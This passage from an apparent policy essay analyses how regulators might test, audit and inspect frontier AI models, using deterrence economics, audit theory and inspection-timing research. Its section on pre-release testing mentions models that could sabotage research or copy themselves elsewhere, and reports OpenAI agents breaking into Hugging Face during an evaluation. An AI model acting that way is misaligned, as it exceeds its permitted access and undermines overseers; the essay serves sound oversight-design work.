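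Thomas adds the practical argument that a regulator can more easily check whether a company followed a procedure than whether a model is safe. That is true, but a company can follow a sound procedure and still produce a dangerous model. OpenAI let a government institute test GPT-5.5, worked on the problem and arranged further tests. An inspector might well have approved of each step, but that approval wouldn't have shown whether the final safeguards worked.

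The numerical example shows how the two kinds of evidence combine. Suppose inspections find that 80% of models from careful companies are safe, compared with 20% from careless ones. Each model then takes one required test. As before, a safe model passes with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3, whichever company made it.

| Developer | Belief in "safe" before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
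|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Careless | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.03 |

A regulator that considered only how careful the developer was would approve a careful developer's model even if it had failed its test and was probably unsafe. If the regulator considered only the test result, it would treat a passing model from a careless developer the same as one from a careful developer, even though the careless developer's model is still more likely to be unsafe than safe.

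Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements may concern the properties of models, as long as those requirements are part of a wider regime for the company. They take no position on what the requirements should be. A law could therefore use spending to decide which companies it covers and still require each one to put every new model through the same tests.

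## When should results be verified and tests repeated?

A regulator can't recheck every result that developers report, and a result that was accurate in January may be out of date by June. The regulator therefore has to decide how often to verify results and when to repeat tests. Developers will respond to those decisions, because a company that knows when the next check is coming can plan around it.

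### When does misreporting pay?

A developer that is tempted to report a false result can compare what it would gain with the penalty it expects. Economists have studied deterrence in these terms since Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968. Misreporting pays if:

gain > chance of an audit × chance that the audit detects the lie × fine

Suppose a false pass is worth $50 million to a developer (an invented figure). California's SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025). Even if the state audited every report and caught every lie, a developer fined the maximum for one violation would still come out $49 million ahead. A prosecutor could charge several violations but would have to prove 50, each with the maximum penalty, to wipe out the gain.

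The larger penalties in other laws and drafts would do better. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum penalty of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes an earlier bill with penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover. The table assumes a computing cost of $1 billion and a turnover of $40 billion.

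| Maximum fine | Combined chance of audit and detection needed to deter a $50 million gain |
|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53) | Not possible |
| $10 million (earlier version of SB 53) | Not possible |
| $100 million (10% of computing cost) | 50% |
| $300 million (30% of computing cost) | 17% |
| $1.2 billion (3% of turnover) | 4.2% |

If a regulator imposed the maximum European fine, it could deter this developer by auditing one report in ten and catching half the lies in those it audited, because the expected fine would be $60 million. If developers expected a tenth of the maximum, the chance of a lie being both audited and caught would have to be about 42%. Developers might expect even less, since the FDA has never fined anyone for missing trial results.

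The chance of detection also depends on the kind of misreporting. An auditor who reruns a test will probably notice an invented score. A deliberately weak test is much harder to prove, and it may not be illegal. If audits cover one report in ten and detect 90% of invented scores but only 10% of deliberately weak tests, the expected fine is $108 million for inventing a score and $12 million for running a weak test. A developer with $50 million to gain would then run a weak test rather than invent a score.

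### Do reputation and lawsuits help?

A developer caught lying may also lose customers. If it would lose $400 million in business, a combined 12.5% chance of being caught would be enough to deter it without a fine. This deterrent works only if customers care about a risk that falls mostly on other people.

Lawsuits are a less predictable deterrent. Dye showed in 2017 that if courts increase the damages that firms owe investors for withholding bad news, firms may withhold more of it. Investors who expect compensation will pay more for shares in a firm that discloses nothing, which gives the firm more reason to withhold.

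In the earlier example, where quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a developer has a test result half the time, a developer that faces no damages hides any result below 0.41. If a court always discovers the hidden result and makes the developer repay half of what investors overpaid, the cut-off rises to 0.45. A fine paid to the state has the opposite effect, because investors receive none of it. A fine of 0.1 that is always imposed for hiding a result would lower the cut-off to 0.32.

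Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2024), in *Damages and Materiality*, find that Dye's result doesn't always hold when managers receive news at random times between compulsory reports. In their model, higher damages can make a firm switch from disclosing only good news to disclosing everything. In any case, most people harmed by an AI catastrophe would not be investors, so Dye's argument is a reason for caution about shareholder lawsuits, not about compensation for victims.

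### Which reports should the regulator check?

In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend studied a problem he called costly state verification, in which a borrower knows how well its business has done but the lender can find out only by paying for an inspection. In Townsend's solution, the borrower owes a fixed sum and the lender inspects only when the borrower claims that it can't pay. The lender doesn't need to check a claim that the borrower can pay, because nobody gains by pretending to be able to pay. Similarly, an AI regulator has little reason to check a reported failure on a test, since developers want to report passes.

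It doesn't have to check every pass either. Mookherjee and Png showed in 1989 that in very general circumstances, a tax authority does best to audit some reports at random and reward audited taxpayers who told the truth. If the fine for a false pass is $200 million and audits detect every lie, auditing slightly more than a quarter of passes would deter a lie that gains the developer $50 million. Testing every model cost $36 million a year in the earlier example, so rechecking a quarter of them would cost about $9 million.

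Rewarding honest developers could make up for a low fine, but California's is too low for that. With a $1 million penalty and a guaranteed audit, an honest developer would need a $49 million reward, which no state would pay.

A regulator with few auditors can concentrate on the reports that matter most. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies how to allocate a good among people who all want as much as possible when the allocator can audit only some of them. In the best policy, whether a person's report is above or below a cut-off helps determine whether they face a random audit.

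Random audits are hard to sustain. If they deter all false reporting, the regulator finds nothing and is tempted to stop auditing to save money. Developers that notice the audits have stopped can then start lying. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, points out that a costly audit may no longer be worth doing when the time comes, and that outsiders can hardly tell whether someone is following a random policy.

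*Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) proposes that the government hand tax audit policy to a separate manager and base the manager's rewards on overall figures that everyone can see. An AI regulator could likewise give an audit office its own budget and choose the reports to audit by public lottery, so that anyone could check whether the office had audited the ones drawn.

### Random inspections or fixed dates?

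Pre-announced inspections encourage window dressing: firms make an effort just before an inspection and relax afterwards. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) analyzes when a regulator should accept this problem. In the paper's model, a firm's quality changes over time and depends partly on effort that outsiders can't see. The firm profits from its reputation, and each inspection reveals its quality to the public.

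If the regulator mainly wants to make the firm work hard, it should inspect at random, with the same chance of a visit next week whether the last one was yesterday or two years ago. If it mainly wants information, it should inspect at fixed intervals, since inspecting again after a few days would reveal little new. Restaurant hygiene inspectors typically come at random, while American aircraft have some checks after every 400 to 600 hours of flying.

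Random inspections can be less frequent than scheduled ones and still give developers a reason to be careful, because the next one might always be only days away. Suppose the effect of careful work on a later inspection halves every eight months, and a developer is careful only if it expects at least half the effect to remain. Scheduled inspections would then have to be at most eight months apart, or 1.5 a year, to keep the developer careful even on the day after an inspection. If the dates are random, about one a year is enough.

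When both aims matter, Varas and colleagues find that the best policy mixes scheduled and random inspections. Each firm gets a break of fixed length after an inspection. When the break ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest in a pool for random inspection.

*Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) finds that periodic inspections are best when a worker's effort mainly speeds up a breakthrough, and random inspections are best when it mainly delays a breakdown. Safety work at an AI company seems closer to preventing breakdowns.

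Whether a regulator should announce its tests of frontier models probably depends on what it is testing. A model that can design a virus will still be able to do so on a scheduled test date, so the regulator can announce tests for dangerous abilities. Safeguards are easier to adjust for an inspection. A developer could tighten its filters the week before and loosen them afterwards because customers had complained about refusals. Unannounced checks therefore suit safeguards better, and the regulator can make these checks through the same public service that customers use.

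### Why a good result should lead to another test

Schedules can also depend on earlier results, as they already do in the US system for allocating donated livers. The system ranks most patients by their Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) score, which is calculated from laboratory tests. Sicker patients have higher scores and get priority. Transplant centres must update the scores of the sickest group every seven days, and those of the other groups every month, three months or year. Centres can also submit new scores sooner.

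Administrative records show that centres use this freedom selectively, according to a study by Muñoz-Rodríguez, Gordon and Katariya described in *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026). Centres promptly reported changes that raised a patient's priority but tended to wait until the end of the permitted period to report changes that lowered it. Some of this could be innocent, since a patient who gets worse is more likely to visit a hospital and have blood taken.

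Strategic behaviour is still plausible, because doctors had manipulated the previous system too. *Rationing deceased-donor transplants under asymmetric information* (Muñoz-Rodriguez, 2021) describes how liver patients in intensive care used to get the highest priority for a transplant. When the MELD score replaced that rule in 2002, liver patients' use of intensive care fell significantly. The doctors were trying to save their own patients, so good intentions evidently don't prevent selective reporting.

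Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez model this problem with two dates. They don't discuss AI, so applying their work to frontier models is an inference. Applied to AI, a regulator decides on the second date whether an AI model may stay on the market. The regulator wants to allow only models that are safe on that date, while the developer wants permission either way. Safety can change between the dates, for example because of an update or a new method of attack. On each date, the developer can pay for a test that reveals whether the model is safe, and it sometimes learns this by chance without paying. It can hide a result but can't forge one. The regulator announces its rule in advance and can't use fines.

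In the following example, 80% of models are safe on the first date, and each model stays safe or unsafe with probability 0.8. A developer that doesn't test its model still learns by chance whether it is safe 20% of the time. Permission is worth $100 million to a developer, and each test costs the developer $20 million. The regulator's loss from each test is 24% of its loss from a wrong decision.

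A regulator that ignored the developer's motives would require no test on the first date. On the second date, it would require one only if the developer had not yet volunteered a result. It would rely on any volunteered result, good or bad, because good and bad results are equally likely to have gone out of date.

The developer can exploit this rule by testing privately on the first date. If the result is good, the developer reports it and gets permission without another test. If the result is bad, the developer doesn't disclose it, skips the required test on the second date and hopes to come across good news by chance. This strategy earns it $60.8 million on average, compared with $54.6 million if it runs only the tests that the regulator requires.

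The better rule is to require a second test when a developer reports a good result or no result, but not when it reports a bad one. The table shows what happens to 100 models.

| Rule for the second date | Tests run | Unsafe models allowed | Safe models refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test only after silence, if developers were honest | 80 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Test only after silence, with strategic developers | 100 | 16 | 3.2 |
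| Test after silence or a good result | 96 | 0 | 0.6 |

A good early result no longer exempts the developer from the second test, so the developer has no reason to pay for a private test. It also has no reason to hide a bad result. If it hid one, the regulator would require a test that the developer expected to fail and wouldn't want to pay for. Hiding a bad result and admitting it are worth exactly the same to the developer, and Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez assume that the developer then admits the result. A real regulator would want to add a small reward for admitting bad results.

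### When the rule fails

The case for asking again after good news depends on what tests cost and on whether evidence can turn up by chance. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez find several situations in which a different rule is better:

- If tests are cheap for both sides, the regulator should require one on the second date whatever the earlier result. In the example, this applies if a test costs the developer at most $16 million and the regulator at most 16% as much as a wrong decision.
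- If tests are expensive enough for the developer, private testing no longer pays. The regulator may then do best to accept a good first result and let the model stay on the market even if bad news follows. In the example, the developer's cost would have to be between about $51 million and $54 million.
- If tests are very expensive for both sides, the regulator should never require one. It should allow only models whose developers happen to have good evidence on the second date.
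- If evidence never turned up by chance, an early report would prove that the developer had run a test without being asked. The regulator could refuse permission in response, and the original rule would work.

The test battery in the earlier examples costs $2 million and a release earns $200 million, so tests are cheap for the developer. If they are also cheap for the regulator, it should retest every model. But a regulator with few staff may find them expensive. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez show that developers may then still test privately and hide bad results, but don't work out the best rule for this case.

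The running example gives a separate reason to retest after a pass. Suppose the regulator approves a model only if the probability that it is safe is at least 0.7, which a single pass achieves. One pass and one failure on independent tests give a probability of 0.30, whichever comes first. A single retest can therefore change the regulator's decision only if the model passed the first test, because a model that failed it would be refused whatever the second result.

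Both arguments count against rewarding a good result with fewer tests. A regulator can instead skip tests for developers that admit to a problem. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, reach a similar conclusion about a company that must keep complying with a rule. In their model, the best policy is to inspect the company regularly but suspend inspections while it says that it isn't complying. For AI, that would mean keeping a failed model off the market and testing it again only once the developer claims to have fixed it.

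### How quickly do results go out of date?

Under SB 53, large developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Whether these intervals are short enough depends on how fast capabilities grow.

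One measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. If horizons double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months. The table compares doubling times of four and seven months.

| Time between checks | Growth if horizons double every 4 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
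| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |

At the faster rate, a company whose best model can handle one-hour tasks at one annual audit would have one that can handle eight-hour tasks at the next. If a model crosses a danger threshold at a random point between audits, the regulator learns of it six months later on average with annual audits and six weeks later with quarterly ones.

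Growth of this kind mostly comes from new models. A model released in January doesn't become eight times as capable by December, although better tools may improve what it can do. Testing before each release would therefore catch much of the growth even if audits were annual. It would miss models that a company uses internally for months before release or never releases.

Danger also doesn't rise in proportion to a model's horizon. A model might need only a small improvement to carry out a particular attack, or it might improve eightfold and still be far from capable of it. The regulator could test more often as a model approaches a threshold, just as American aircraft checks depend on hours flown rather than the date.

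### Testing before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that testing models just before release is necessary but not enough. Tests before sale work well for cars and toys because the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. A thief could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue unintended goals, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself to other computers.

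The risk of theft is especially hard to undo. A company can stop customers from misusing a model by withdrawing it, but once the model is trained, a thief can steal the file even if nobody is using it. METR compares AI companies with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which must take strict precautions long before anyone has a product to sell.

Testing models earlier, as METR advises, also requires having security in place earlier, because a test for hacking ability gives a model both a reason and an opportunity to attack something. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

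METR wants developers to forecast what their next models will be able to do and to avoid training any that they can't handle safely. At a minimum, it says, they should test for dangerous capabilities before many of their staff begin to use a model. SB 53 partly addresses this, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its deployment, according to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). But the law doesn't require developers to publish a report on a model's test results until they deploy it, which may be months after they started using it themselves.

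METR doesn't set out a full timetable. One that followed from its argument, and from the research on inspections, might look like this:

| When | What to test | What sets the date |
|---|---|---|
| During training | A few cheap tests for dangerous abilities | Growth in the computing power used, with a maximum gap |
| Before wide internal use | The full battery, without safeguards | The developer's plan to start using the model |
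| Before release | The full battery and the safeguards, on the final version | The planned release |
| After an update | A sample of the battery, and all of it if behaviour has changed | The size of the change |
| While people use the model | Safeguards and company records | Chance |

A developer doesn't need to run many tests during training. If it tests when it has used 1% of the planned computing power, each time that amount doubles, and at the end, it runs eight tests. But the gaps between tests become long. In a 90-day run at a steady pace, the last gap would be about 32 days, so the regulator might also set a maximum gap of two weeks.

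Updates create a different problem because small changes can add up. If a regulator requires a full retest only when an update raises the share of harmful answers by more than two percentage points, a developer could make ten updates that each raise it by one point without triggering a retest. The regulator can prevent this by comparing each update with the last fully tested version rather than the version just before it.

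Any rule about internal models also depends on the regulator knowing the models exist. Releases are public, but a company can train a model and use it for months without telling anyone. In the earlier example, a 60-day wait cost a developer $33 million. With a possible fine of $1.2 billion, hiding a model to avoid that wait would be unprofitable if the regulator had at least a 2.8% chance of finding out. Employees are the most likely to know about a hidden model, so legal protection for whistleblowers is one of the cheapest ways to raise the chance of detection. SB 53 protects only employees who are responsible for safety risks.
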